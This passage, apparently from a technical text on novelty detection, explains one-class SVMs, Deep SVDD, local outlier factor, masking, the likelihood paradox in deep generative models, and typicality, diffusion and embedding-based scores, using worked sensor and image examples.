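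Natural images can also serve as artificial novelties. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) finds that when deep image detectors use them as negative examples, estimating the level set directly does not seem to beat training a classifier, although in principle it should beat a classifier trained on noise. A plausible reason is that other natural images resemble the novelties a camera will capture more closely than noise does. They may still not resemble a failure that nobody foresaw.

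### The one-class support vector machine

The one-class support vector machine estimates a single boundary around normal data instead of the whole density. Schölkopf and colleagues proposed the method in the 2001 paper *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. Their goal was to find a "simple" region where the probability that a normal input falls outside it is chosen in advance.

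The method begins with a kernel k(x, x′), a measure of similarity that equals the inner product of two feature vectors, φ(x) and φ(x′). A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In the feature space, the method looks for a flat surface that separates the reference data from the origin by as wide a margin as possible:

$$\min_{w,\,b,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2 - b + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,\varphi(x_i)\rangle \ge b-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0.$$

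The vector w sets the surface's direction, and b sets its offset. Each slack variable ξᵢ measures how far a reference point falls on the wrong side. A short w keeps the boundary simple, and ν, a number between 0 and 1, controls the penalty for leaving points outside.

In the solution, w is a weighted sum of the reference points' feature vectors. The detector flags a new input x when

$$\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,k(x_i,x) < b, \qquad 0\le a_i\le \frac{1}{\nu n},\qquad \sum_{i=1}^n a_i = 1.$$

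Up to a constant factor, the left-hand side is a kernel density estimate with unequal weights. Points well inside the boundary get a weight of zero, points outside it get the maximum weight, and points exactly on it may get a weight in between. The points with non-zero weights are the support vectors. At ν = 1 every weight is 1/n, which gives the ordinary density estimate.

The weights also show what ν means. They sum to 1, and each point outside the boundary has weight 1/(νn), so at most νn points can lie outside. No weight exceeds 1/(νn), so at least νn points must have a non-zero weight. scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.OneClassSVM* page describes ν as an upper bound on the fraction of training errors and a lower bound on the fraction of support vectors. With 1,000 reference inputs and ν = 0.05, at most 50 lie outside and at least 50 are support vectors. The library's default ν is 0.5, which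 allows the boundary to exclude up to half of the reference data.

The bound applies only to the data used for fitting. If the kernel is very narrow, the region breaks up into small islands around the reference points, and most new normal inputs fall outside them. A user who sets ν to 0.05 may then see a false positive rate near 100%, so the rate needs to be measured on held-out normal inputs.

### Balls, and networks that learn the space

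Support vector data description (SVDD) encloses the data in a ball with centre c and radius R. Ruff and colleagues pose a problem that reduces to

$$\min_{c,\,R}\ \left[R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max\{0,\ \|x_i-c\|^2-R^2\}\right].$$

Raising R² by a small amount adds that amount to the objective and reduces the penalty by 1/(νn) times as much for each point outside the ball. Enlarging the ball therefore lowers the objective as long as more than νn points remain outside. For the standard sensor, ν = 0.05 gives an interval close to ±1.96.

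The penalty on R² also reintroduces the assumption that novelties are spread evenly over the space. Ruff and colleagues derive the SVDD objective from a classification problem under this assumption. The expected penalty for accepting novelties then depends only on the size of the ball, so shrinking the ball reduces that penalty without requiring any examples of novelties.

In the original coordinates, a ball is often the wrong shape. For the sensor with readings around 0 and 10, the interval covers the gap and accepts a reading of 5. On the panel of 1,000 sensors, the ball also accepts the dead panel, which lies at its centre. A Gaussian kernel allows more flexible shapes. It gives every φ(x) a length of 1, so the squared distance from φ(x) to c is 1 + ‖c‖² − 2⟨c, φ(x)⟩, and thresholding that distance is the same as thresholding ⟨c, φ(x)⟩. With this kernel, SVDD and the one-class support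 vector machine give the same boundary.

Deep SVDD replaces the fixed kernel with a neural network φ_W whose weights W it learns from the reference data. In its simplest form it minimises the average squared distance to a fixed centre, plus a penalty on the size of the weights:

$$\min_W\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\varphi_W(x_i)-c\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2.$$

This objective has a useless solution in which the network maps every input to c, so the distance term is zero and a novelty scores the same as a normal input. The network can easily learn this solution if it has bias terms (constants added at each layer), because it can set its other weights to zero and produce c from the biases alone. Collapse is also easy if the centre c can change during training. The usual precautions are to fix c before training at the average output of the untrained network, remove the bias terms, and avoid activation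 functions that level off, since a unit whose output has levelled off acts much like a bias.

Normalizing flows, networks that can be run backwards and that assign an exact density to each input, make the missing ingredient visible. A flow f that maps data to a standard Gaussian in d dimensions gives

$$-\log p(x)=\tfrac12\|f(x)\|^2-\log|\det J_f(x)|+\tfrac d2\log 2\pi,$$

where the determinant measures how much f stretches volume near x. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) connects Deep SVDD with the subclass of flows that stretch volume equally everywhere. For these flows the last two terms are the same for every input, so ranking inputs by density is identical to ranking them by distance from the origin, as Deep SVDD does with its own centre.

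The determinant still matters during training. Suppose the data have unit variance in every coordinate and the network multiplies them by a. The Deep SVDD distance averages da², which falls to zero as a shrinks. The flow's average loss is d(a²/2 − log a) plus a constant, which is lowest at a = 1, so shrinking all the data to a point no longer minimizes the loss.

Flows avoid collapse, but they cannot reduce the number of dimensions, and their likelihoods fail in other ways. Deep SVDD can reduce dimensions, but it can still partially collapse even with the usual precautions. Training rewards the network for discarding whatever varies among normal inputs, so the detector misses a novelty that differs only in a discarded feature. Fitting a one-class detector to the embeddings of an already trained network avoids collapse because the network's weights stay fixed.

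### Comparing a point with its own neighbourhood

Normal data often contain both tight and loose groups, and a single density threshold can't suit both. Ruff and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial data set of one large and one small crescent. A kernel density estimate fits these data poorly because all its kernels have the same width. The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues proposed in 2000, compares each point's density with that of its neighbours.

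Let N_k(x) be the k nearest reference points to x, and d_k(o) the distance from a reference point o to its own k-th nearest neighbour. LOF first computes a local density, then a ratio:

$$\operatorname{lrd}_k(x)=\left[\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\max\{d_k(o),\|x-o\|\}\right]^{-1},\qquad \operatorname{LOF}_k(x)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{\operatorname{lrd}_k(o)}{\operatorname{lrd}_k(x)}.$$

Taking the maximum gives all points very close to o the same distance from it, which reduces random variation. A value around 1 means x is about as densely surrounded as its neighbours, and a larger value means it is more isolated than they are.

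Suppose a sensor's reference readings form a tight group, spaced 0.1 apart from 0 to 1, and a loose group, spaced 2 apart from 10 to 30. A new reading of 2 falls in the gap between them. With k = 2, its nearest neighbours are 1.0 and 0.9, so the distance to the second is 1.1. For every reading in the loose group, the same distance is at least 2. A global threshold that accepts the loose group therefore also accepts the new reading. A kernel estimate with h = 1 has the same problem, because it gives the new reading about three times the density of a typical reading in the loose group.

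LOF detects it. Its average distance to its two neighbours is 1.05, so its local density is 1/1.05, or 0.95. Each neighbour has a local density of 1/0.15, or 6.67. The ratio of the neighbours' density to its own is 7.0, while no reference reading scores above 1.25.

The comparison also makes a point's LOF depend on which group is nearest. A reading of 9 is in the gap too, but its neighbours belong to the loose group, so its LOF is only 1.17. A reading of 1.3, just outside the tight group, scores 2.33. Whether being 0.3 outside the tight group is more alarming than being 1 outside the loose group depends on the application. Near-duplicates cause trouble for a similar reason. Their local density is extremely high, or infinite if enough copies are identical, so a harmless variation on a boilerplate document can get an enormous score.

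### Masking

In the LOF example, the detector compared a new reading with a separate reference sample. People who clean data or search logs often have no such sample, so they compare each input with the others in the pool. If the pool contains a group of similar novelties, they can look normal because they are each other's neighbours, an effect called masking.

Suppose a pool of 1,000 inputs to the panel of 1,000 sensors contains 950 normal inputs and 50 from a fault that adds 1 to every reading and halves the readings' spread. Each input's score is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour.

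| Where the detector looks for neighbours | k | Typical normal input | Typical novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pool itself | 20 | 42.9 | 22.3 |
| The pool itself | 60 | 43.4 | 45.4 |
| 1,000 clean reference inputs | 20 | 42.9 | 45.6 |

With k = 20 and the pool as its own reference, all 20 nearest neighbours of a novelty are among the other 49 novelties. The novelties get the lowest scores in the pool, so the AUROC is essentially zero. LOF also misses them, because the density around each novelty is about the same as the density around its neighbours.

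With a clean reference sample, a novelty's nearest neighbours can't include other novelties, and novelties score about 6% higher than normal inputs. Scores within each group vary by only around 1%, so the two groups hardly overlap. Raising k to 60 has nearly the same effect without a clean sample, because at least 11 of each novelty's 60 neighbours must then be normal inputs.

The larger k works here only because the score uses the k-th distance alone. If it used the mean distance to all k neighbours, the 49 close neighbours would keep the average low, and k would have to reach roughly 450 before the novelties scored as high as normal inputs. With either score, k has to exceed the size of a group that nobody has seen yet. A large k also flags rare but legitimate groups, because fifty normal inputs from an unusual customer have the same geometry as 50 faulty ones, and we can't distinguish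 them using the pool alone.

A clean reference sample is often hard to get. Ruff and colleagues model collected data as normal inputs mixed with a share η of undetected anomalies, and suggest that a tighter boundary makes a detector more robust to this contamination. A tighter boundary works better against scattered anomalies than clustered ones. Suppose 2% of a sensor's reference readings come from a fault that returns values around 6, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The density of these readings peaks at 0.16, almost three times the usual threshold of 0.058, so the boundary includes them in the normal region. A threshold high enough to exclude them would also flag about 18% of normal readings. It is safer to take reference data from a period or source with independent evidence that the system was working, and to inspect small dense groups before fitting anything.

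### Maps of thin regions

The same estimates can also map where the reference data are sparse, which can help someone decide what data to collect.

In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) combined 29 public data sets into SkinMap, an atlas of 1,135,082 skin images. They embedded the images in 1,024 dimensions, fitted a Gaussian mixture to the embeddings, and marked the 2.5% of images with the highest log-density and the 2.5% with the lowest. The densest regions mostly held common moles and nearly indistinguishable patches of skin. The least dense regions often held images unrelated to dermatology, reconstruction artefacts and heavily obscured photographs.

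This makes low density useful for cleaning data, but it is weak evidence of a medically relevant gap in the collection. The percentile rule would mark about 28,000 images as low-density however complete the collection was. The clearest evidence of missing patients came from counting skin-type labels. The two darkest of the six standard skin types accounted for 5.8% of the images, compared with 43.8% in the baseline for dermatology visits worldwide. A model had inferred nearly all of these labels, although it agreed well with dermatologists on a sample of 150 cases.

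Gröger and colleagues also looked for holes, which are empty regions surrounded by data. To make distances less sensitive to noise, they linked each image to its nearest neighbours and treated the links as electrical resistors. Two images joined by many short paths have low resistance between them and count as close. The method then connects images at gradually larger distances and records when each loop appears and when it fills in. The loops that last longest mark the most prominent holes.

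Labels such as "nail disease" and "nail psoriasis" dominated the images around the most persistent hole. Dermoscopy images (close-ups through a skin microscope) of the lower limb, head and neck bordered another hole. Gröger and colleagues interpret such holes as valid clinical appearances that are missing from the data. They separately counted the labels and found few nail images, which supports the call to collect more. But a hole may not correspond to any possible image. For example, photographs of an object turned through a full circle can form a ring in an embedding, with no possible photograph in the middle. We also can't tell from the labels on the border how well a diagnostic model would perform on images from inside the hole.

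The estimate of each hole's volume needs particular caution. It treats the hole as a ball whose radius is the typical distance from the hole's centre to its border. In 1,024 dimensions, a 1% increase in the radius multiplies the volume by about 27,000, so small errors in the radius make any comparison of the holes' volumes unreliable.

Counting examples in grid cells is a simpler way to find regions with little data. Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, used this method to decide which new maths problems to generate for training small language models. They reduced embeddings of more than 4,000 coordinates to two or three, divided the space into a grid, and counted the training examples in each cell. For one model, most cells held 30 to 50 examples, and a threshold of ten marked about 1,000 cells as sparse.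 The rule skips empty cells, so unlike the search for holes it finds only topics with at least some data. Reducing the dimensions is practically unavoidable, because ten divisions per axis give 1,000 cells in three dimensions but ten billion in ten. The reduction can also create or hide gaps, particularly with t-SNE, which preserves neighbourhoods better than density.

This work goes further than the skin atlas by comparing density with performance. Across regions of a three-dimensional reduction, the number of training examples in each region had a correlation of 0.81 with the model's accuracy there (the reported p-value implies about 45 regions). This is direct evidence that models can do worse where data are sparse, although it comes from three models and two maths benchmarks. It doesn't establish that the lack of data caused the errors, because unusual problems may also be harder.

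The training experiment offers some evidence on cause. Jayaraman and colleagues generated new problems from sparse cells and compared them with problems generated from random examples. After training on 500 new problems, one model, Mistral 7B, scored 62% on a benchmark of school maths problems, compared with 35% for random selection. With 4,500, the gap narrowed to 74.6% against 72.3%. Random selection did better in one of the 18 comparisons. The targeted procedure also blended two existing problems to make each new one, while the random procedure started from a single problem, so some of the gain may come from the blending.

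A thin region therefore indicates missing data, but whether the model fails there still has to be tested. The region may contain only artefacts or no possible inputs at all, or the model may generalise across it, as the classifier did on most of the brightened photographs. A test needs real inputs from the region with known correct answers, and inputs of similar difficulty from a dense region for comparison.

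## Why learned likelihoods can rate novel inputs as normal

A kernel density estimate of raw images would need far more data than anyone can collect. Deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn to produce new examples like their training data, seem to avoid this problem because many of them also give an exact or approximate density for any input. The obvious way to detect novel inputs is to train such a model on the reference data and flag inputs with low density. Christopher Bishop suggested using density models this way in 1994, and researchers were still recommending it in 2017.

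### House numbers and photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, then measured the density it assigned to held-out CIFAR-10 images and to SVHN images of house numbers. They reported bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. The average was 3.46 for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for SVHN. Over an image's 3,072 pixel values, that gap makes the density of a typical SVHN image about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

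The whole distribution of house-number densities lay higher, so outliers did not cause the difference. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) showed the same reversal, with 2.96 bits for held-out clothing and 1.83 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. Two other kinds of generative model also showed the reversal, and averaging five separately trained Glows made almost no difference. But a Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 the higher density. Under the CIFAR-10 model, images of a single flat colour received the highest density of all, at 0.59 bits.

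### A narrow distribution inside a wide one

The narrow Gaussian inside a wide one, which Zhang and Wischik use to show that even an exact density can mislead, also suggests how the effect can become so strong in images. If the standard deviation is 1 for normal readings and σ for novelties, the exact density p gives

$$E[\log p(x)] = -\tfrac12\log 2\pi - \begin{cases}1/2 & \text{for normal readings}\\ \sigma^2/2 & \text{for novelties.}\end{cases}$$

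The log density of novel inputs is higher than that of normal inputs by an average of (1 − σ²)/2 per coordinate. With σ = 0.9 the difference is only 0.095, and for one sensor the density score has an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Over 3,072 independent coordinates the difference adds up to 292, while the log densities of normal inputs have a standard deviation of 39, so the AUROC is practically zero.

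Nalisnick and colleagues applied similar reasoning to images. If normal data and novelties share the mean x₀ and have covariance matrices Σ_p and Σ_q, the gain is approximately

$$\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\!\left[\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_p)\right].$$

For the standard Gaussian, the curvature matrix ∇² log p is minus the identity, so the formula again gives (1 − σ²)/2 per coordinate. SVHN's pixel variance is lower than CIFAR-10's in all three colour channels, by 20%, 11% and 21%. The formula therefore predicts that flows that stretch volume equally everywhere will assign SVHN a higher density than CIFAR-10, whatever the network's weights, and a flow of this type did so. Greying the images, which reduces their variance, raised the density of both data sets.

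They concede that the approximation is crude, and it does not cover the ordinary Glow, which can stretch volume by a different amount at each input. In that model, the transformed house numbers were slightly less probable than the transformed photographs, but the volume term was large enough to give the house numbers the higher overall likelihood.

### The choice of units

Replacing readings with percentiles flattened the sensor's density, and other changes of units can reverse the order of two inputs. Suppose the logarithm of a dust reading follows a standard Gaussian. On the logarithmic scale, a reading of 1 has a density of 0.40 and a reading of 0.37 has a density of 0.24. To convert to the raw scale y, we apply

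$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dy}\right|,$$

which here means dividing by the reading itself. The reading of 1 keeps its density of 0.40, but the reading of 0.37 now has 0.66 and looks the more normal of the two.

Le Lan and Dinh argued in 2021 that this dependence on coordinates causes the paradox, according to Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. The dependence rules out any general guarantee that novel inputs have low density, since a suitable change of coordinates can give them high density. But it doesn't explain why, in ordinary pixel coordinates, the inputs with the highest density are so consistently the simple ones.

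### Competing explanations

An exact identity helps to sort the other explanations. Let H be the entropy of a distribution, the average of its own negative log density, which measures how spread out it is. Let KL(q‖p) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly p describes data from q. Then

$$E_q[\log p] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad E_p[\log p] = -H(p).$$

Novel inputs from a distribution q get a higher average log-likelihood under the normal data's distribution p than normal inputs do when H(p) − H(q) exceeds KL(q‖p). This means that q is more concentrated than p by more than the mismatch between them. Kamkari and colleagues attribute this kind of entropy explanation to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem.

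*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) attributes the paradox to the typical set. On this account, images of house numbers have high density but lie outside the typical set, like the dead sensor panel. This fits the observation that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number. But some novel inputs are typical by this measure. When the same researchers trained Glow on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the distributions of the model's densities for faces and for CIFAR images peaked at nearly the same value.

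Other proposed explanations involve the images' content. Zhang and Wischik summarise two of them. Serrà and colleagues observed that complex images tend to have low densities, and Ren and colleagues found that an image's background confounds its likelihood. The flat-colour images support the observation about complexity. Kamkari and colleagues also cite earlier work in which flows mainly learned fine local detail and correlations between neighbouring pixels, which simple and complex images can share whatever they depict.

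Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the paradox to poor density estimation. They argue that the true density should be close to zero for images of house numbers, because no CIFAR-10 class consists of them. If the model's density were exact, the divergence in the identity would then be very large, and the paradox could not arise. Kamkari and colleagues object that their flow trained on FashionMNIST also gave higher densities to MNIST digits than to its own generated images. Those images follow the model's density by construction, so the reversal does not depend on a mismatch between the model and its training data.

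I think both observations can hold, because training hardly penalises this error.

If a model assigns a millionth of its probability to kinds of images absent from its training data, its average training loss rises by only about a millionth of a nat (the natural-log unit of information), out of roughly 7,400 nats per CIFAR-10 image. The model can therefore fit the normal data very well and still assign far too high a likelihood to images of house numbers.

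Kamkari and colleagues show how a region with very little probability can have a high density. A model in three dimensions might have two separate parts. The large part holds nearly all the probability and extends by 1 in two directions and by 10⁻⁸ in the third. The small part holds a millionth of the probability, so only one sample in a million comes from it. It extends by 1 in one direction and by 10⁻⁸ in the other two, which gives it so little volume that its peak density is 100 times that of the large part.

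This also explains the asymmetry. Novelties of higher intrinsic dimension than the normal data fill more volume, so a high density over them would use up a lot of probability, and the model would generate them. The flows' estimates were consistent with this. The model trained on clothing gave digits higher densities and lower local dimensions than clothing, while the model trained on digits gave clothing lower densities than digits. Low dimension doesn't explain why the density spikes occur on digits or house numbers in particular, so Kamkari and colleagues rely on the findings about local pixel correlations to explain that.

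### Testing for typicality

The typicality test flags densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low. It works on a batch of M inputs:

1. Average the negative log density over the training data to estimate the model's entropy.
2. Draw many batches of M from held-out normal data, with replacement, and record how far each batch's average lies from that estimate.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
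4. Flag a new batch if its own distance exceeds the threshold.

With M = 1, the test puts a two-sided limit on the density of a single input. Larger batches make the average more stable, so smaller shifts become visible. Nalisnick and colleagues measured the share of novel batches that the test flagged, while it also flagged between 1% and 5% of the normal batches in these cases:

| Model and training data | Novel images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
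|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the last row, the likelihoods of letters and clothing overlapped almost completely. A kernel two-sample test, which uses the model but also compares the images themselves, flagged 36% of the pairs and all of the larger batches. The same test did worse on MNIST digits, flagging 27% of batches of ten, while the typicality test flagged all of them.

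Every novel batch in these experiments contained only novelties, which made detection far easier than when a few novelties are mixed with normal inputs. If novelties make up 6% of a batch, the average shifts only 6% as much, and the test needs about 280 times as many inputs to detect the shift. Some groups of novelties don't shift the average at all. For example, readings from the worn part that always returns a value near 1 have a negative log density of 1.42, the same as the average for normal readings, so the test misses them even when they make up the whole batch.

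### Dividing by a background model

The optimal ratio of novel to normal density, q(x)/p(x), does not depend on the units, because a change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor. Since nobody has the density of unforeseen novelties, several methods substitute another model for it. As Zhang and Wischik describe the approach of Ren and colleagues, it perturbs the normal images to destroy their content while preserving their background statistics, trains a second model on the result, and scores each input by

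$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{background}}(x) - \log p_{\text{normal}}(x).$$

If both models respond to the background in the same way, its contribution cancels and the content decides the score.

Serrà and colleagues replace the second model with an ordinary compression program. Their score, signed so that higher values mean more novel, is −log₂ p(x) − L(x), where L(x) is the compressed size in bits. Under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, a typical photograph has a negative log density of about 10,600 bits and a house-number image about 7,300. If the images compress to 18,000 and 12,000 bits, their scores are −7,400 and −4,700, so the house number now ranks as more novel.

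Zhang and Wischik regard such ratios as principled rather than as patches for a broken method. But the principle guarantees the best result only when the substitute matches the real novelties, and the experiments below show how much the results depend on that match.

### Two thresholds

Kamkari and colleagues keep the original density and add a check on local intrinsic dimension. They classify an input as normal only if both its density and its estimated dimension are high enough. For a flow, the estimated dimension is the number of directions in which a small change in the flow's Gaussian input noticeably changes the image. They set the cut-off for "noticeably" by matching a nearest-neighbour estimate on the training data, so this step requires no novel inputs.

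They compared the methods on the same trained flows, with these AUROCs:

| Normal data | Novelties | Density alone | Complexity correction | Background ratio | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 | 0.951 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 0.085 | 0.935 | 0.639 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.396 | 0.655 |
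| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 | 0.987 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.099 | 0.996 |

The complexity correction and the background ratio both lose accuracy where density alone already works. When the normal data are house numbers, a photograph's complexity helps identify it as novel, but the correction subtracts that complexity.

The last column somewhat overstates the dual method's performance. A detector with two thresholds has no single ROC curve, so Kamkari and colleagues used the best pair of thresholds at each false positive rate, which can only be found with the novel inputs. The result also cannot be worse than that of density alone, because a low enough dimension threshold disables the second check. The gains on the hard dataset pairs are far too large for this to explain them fully, but a user who must choose both thresholds from normal data should expect smaller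 gains.

The method also misses different anomalies from those the typicality test misses. Under an exact Gaussian model of the 1,000-sensor panel, the dead panel has the highest possible density and the same local dimension as every other point, so the method's two thresholds accept it, while the typicality test rejects it.

### Scores from diffusion models

By learning to remove noise from images, diffusion models learn the gradient of the log density at each noise level. Their likelihoods can also rate novel inputs as normal. In the comparison by Kamkari and colleagues, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.064 against SVHN, which the dimension check raised to 0.944. Newer detectors use the gradients or the denoised images directly.

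Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, compare the size of the gradient with the curvature of the log density:

$$T(x)=\frac{\|\nabla\log p(x)\|^2}{-\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2\log p(x)}.$$

For normal data, the numerator and denominator have equal averages. On the sensor panel, T is the squared length divided by 1,000, so it stays near 1 for normal inputs and falls to 0 for the dead panel. Because T varies between real data sets, the method fits a kernel density estimate to its values for normal images and flags inputs whose values are unusually high or low. It does this at two noise levels and keeps the higher anomaly score.

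With CIFAR-10 as normal, SCOPED reached an AUROC of 0.814 against SVHN and 0.940 against CelebA. Its average over nine pairs of data sets was 0.892, compared with 0.918 for DiffPath, an earlier diffusion method, and 0.832 for the typicality test on Glow. It needs two passes through the network and two derivative calculations of similar cost, whereas DiffPath needs ten passes in sequence. (The network had learned from CelebA faces throughout, and the normal data served only to fit the density of T.)

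CIFAR-100 is much harder to tell from CIFAR-10, since both contain small photographs of everyday things. On this pair, SCOPED had an AUROC of 0.477, DiffPath 0.590 and the typicality test 0.548, although an energy-based model reached 0.830. When Barkley and colleagues used the novel images to choose the best single noise level, SCOPED's AUROC rose to 0.768. Some noise level therefore held useful information, but the normal data did not show which one.

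Any single score has a more basic limit, described by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath. Unless inputs with the same score are practically identical, some other distribution produces exactly the same scores as the normal data. For example, a fault might drop the minus sign from every reading on the sensor panel. The squared length doesn't change, so density, typicality and T all have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, however many inputs arrive. Yet the average reading on a panel jumps from about 0 to 0.8, against a usual variation of 0.03. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) extends the result, proving that any one score can also fail to distinguish two kinds of novelty from each other.

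The DISC detector therefore keeps many measurements of each input. It adds noise to the input at several levels, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and compares each result with the original by pixel error, perceived similarity, structure and texture. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, then scores the vector of these measurements. When ImageNet images were treated as normal, DISC's average AUROC was 0.740, compared with 0.653 for the best classifier-based detector. On CIFAR-10, its average was 0.826, slightly below the best classifier-based detector's 0.842.

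The vectors also carry some information about what kind of novelty an input is. Jaziri and colleagues used them to cluster novelties of five kinds, including altered ImageNet images and handwritten digits, and matched 48% to the right kind. Clustering on the combined scores of the ordinary detectors matched 23%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five equal groups. On CIFAR-10 the vectors had almost no advantage, at 51% against 49%. The researchers gave the algorithm the number of groups in advance, and the groups were data sets or types of image alteration, so the experiment doesn't test whether the algorithm would find inputs on which a model fails for a shared reason.

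### Better models, worse detectors

Li and colleagues doubt that better generative models will solve the problem, because a model of normal data contains no information about where the novelties are. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the embeddings of an ImageNet classifier, then gradually replaced the fitted covariances with the identity matrix. Detection steadily improved even as the fit to normal data got worse. Among flows trained on CelebA, those that fitted faces more closely were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10. A Diffusion Transformer, a more modern generative model, also failed badly when they used its training loss as the score. They also doubt that typicality solves the problem, since its several definitions can lead to very different detectors and the choice among them can be arbitrary.

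Their simplest example uses the sensor fault that adds 2 to every reading, where a one-sided rule beat the density rule. A Gaussian model centred far to the left of the normal readings fits them badly, but it ranks readings in the same order as the one-sided rule. Its AUROC is therefore 0.92, compared with 0.86 for the exact density. If the fault subtracted 2 instead, the exact density would still score 0.86, but the misplaced model would score 0.08.

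## Scoring inputs one at a time with a trained network

Most point-wise detectors score each input using the logits or embedding that a pretrained classifier produces for it, rather than modelling whole images. This takes little computation and needs no retraining.

### Four scores on one example

Suppose a classifier separates cars from trucks and represents each image by two numbers, z₁ and z₂. Car embeddings centre on (−2, 0) and truck embeddings on (2, 0). Within each class, z₁ has a standard deviation of 1 and z₂ a standard deviation of 0.2. The logits are −2z₁ for "car" and 2z₁ for "truck", which give the correct class probabilities for these data. The training set has 1,000 images of each class.

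The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability. The softmax function turns the logits ℓ into class probabilities, and the score is high when even the most probable class is doubtful:

$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x)=1-\max_c \frac{e^{\ell_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j(x)}}.$$

The energy score uses the combined size of the logits instead:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=-\log\sum_c e^{\ell_c(x)}.$$

Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 10. The softmax score therefore measures uncertainty about which known class to choose, while the energy measures how weakly the network responds to all the known classes together.

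The other two scores use the embedding z. The Mahalanobis distance runs from z to the nearest class mean μ, in units of the spread of normal data in each direction, which the covariance matrix Σ records. The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score is the plain distance to the k-th closest training embedding:

$$s_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c),\qquad s_{\text{kNN}}(x)=\|z-z_{(k)}\|.$$

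With k = 10, three inputs score as follows:

| Input | Embedding | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis (squared) | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | (1, 0.2) | 0.018 | −2.02 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| Pickup, midway between the classes | (0, 0) | 0.50 | −0.69 | 4.0 | 0.12 |
| Dog | (2.5, 1) | 0.00005 | −5.00 | 25.3 | 0.67 |

The pickup gets the most anomalous softmax and energy scores of the three inputs, and the dog gets the most normal, because the dog resembles a truck in z₁ and the logits don't depend on z₂. A softmax threshold low enough to flag the dog would also flag about 69% of vehicles. The two embedding scores detect the dog easily. A Mahalanobis threshold of 6.0 accepts 95% of vehicles, including the pickup.

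The Mahalanobis and kNN distances in embedding space are both density estimates. If each class is Gaussian with covariance Σ, the negative log density of a class at z is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. A distance r to the kth nearest of n training points in m dimensions suggests a density proportional to k/(nrᵐ), so a larger distance means a lower density. Stretching one coordinate can change the kNN ranking, but the Mahalanobis distance adjusts for it through Σ.

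### Features that the classifier never learned

The dog is detectable only because of the feature z₂. Without it, the dog would land at (2.5, 0), and all four scores would be ordinary. Li and colleagues produced this failure in a real network, a small convolutional ResNet-18 trained on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. The network was about 95% accurate on new images of those classes, but its embeddings of dogs, which were not in its training data, lay almost entirely on top of those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

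They then measured how much of this problem remains in two convolutional networks and two vision transformers (ViTs) trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The novelties came from the data sets ImageNet-OOD (photographs of classes outside the 1,000), Textures (close-ups of surfaces), and iNaturalist (plants and animals).

For each pair, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from examples of both normal and novel embeddings, and tested it on held-out embeddings. No real detector gets examples of both. On the harder data sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups. They call the remaining error (1 minus the oracle's AUROC) irreducible and conclude that no feature-based method can remove it.

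That conclusion is too strong, because a linear oracle can miss differences that other detectors find. The panel of sensors stuck near zero has the same average reading as a normal panel, so no linear classifier can separate them, but a simple check on the vector's length catches every case. The oracle's error is good evidence that the novelties are hard to tell apart in these embeddings, but it doesn't rule out a detector that does better.

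### Directions that drown out the difference

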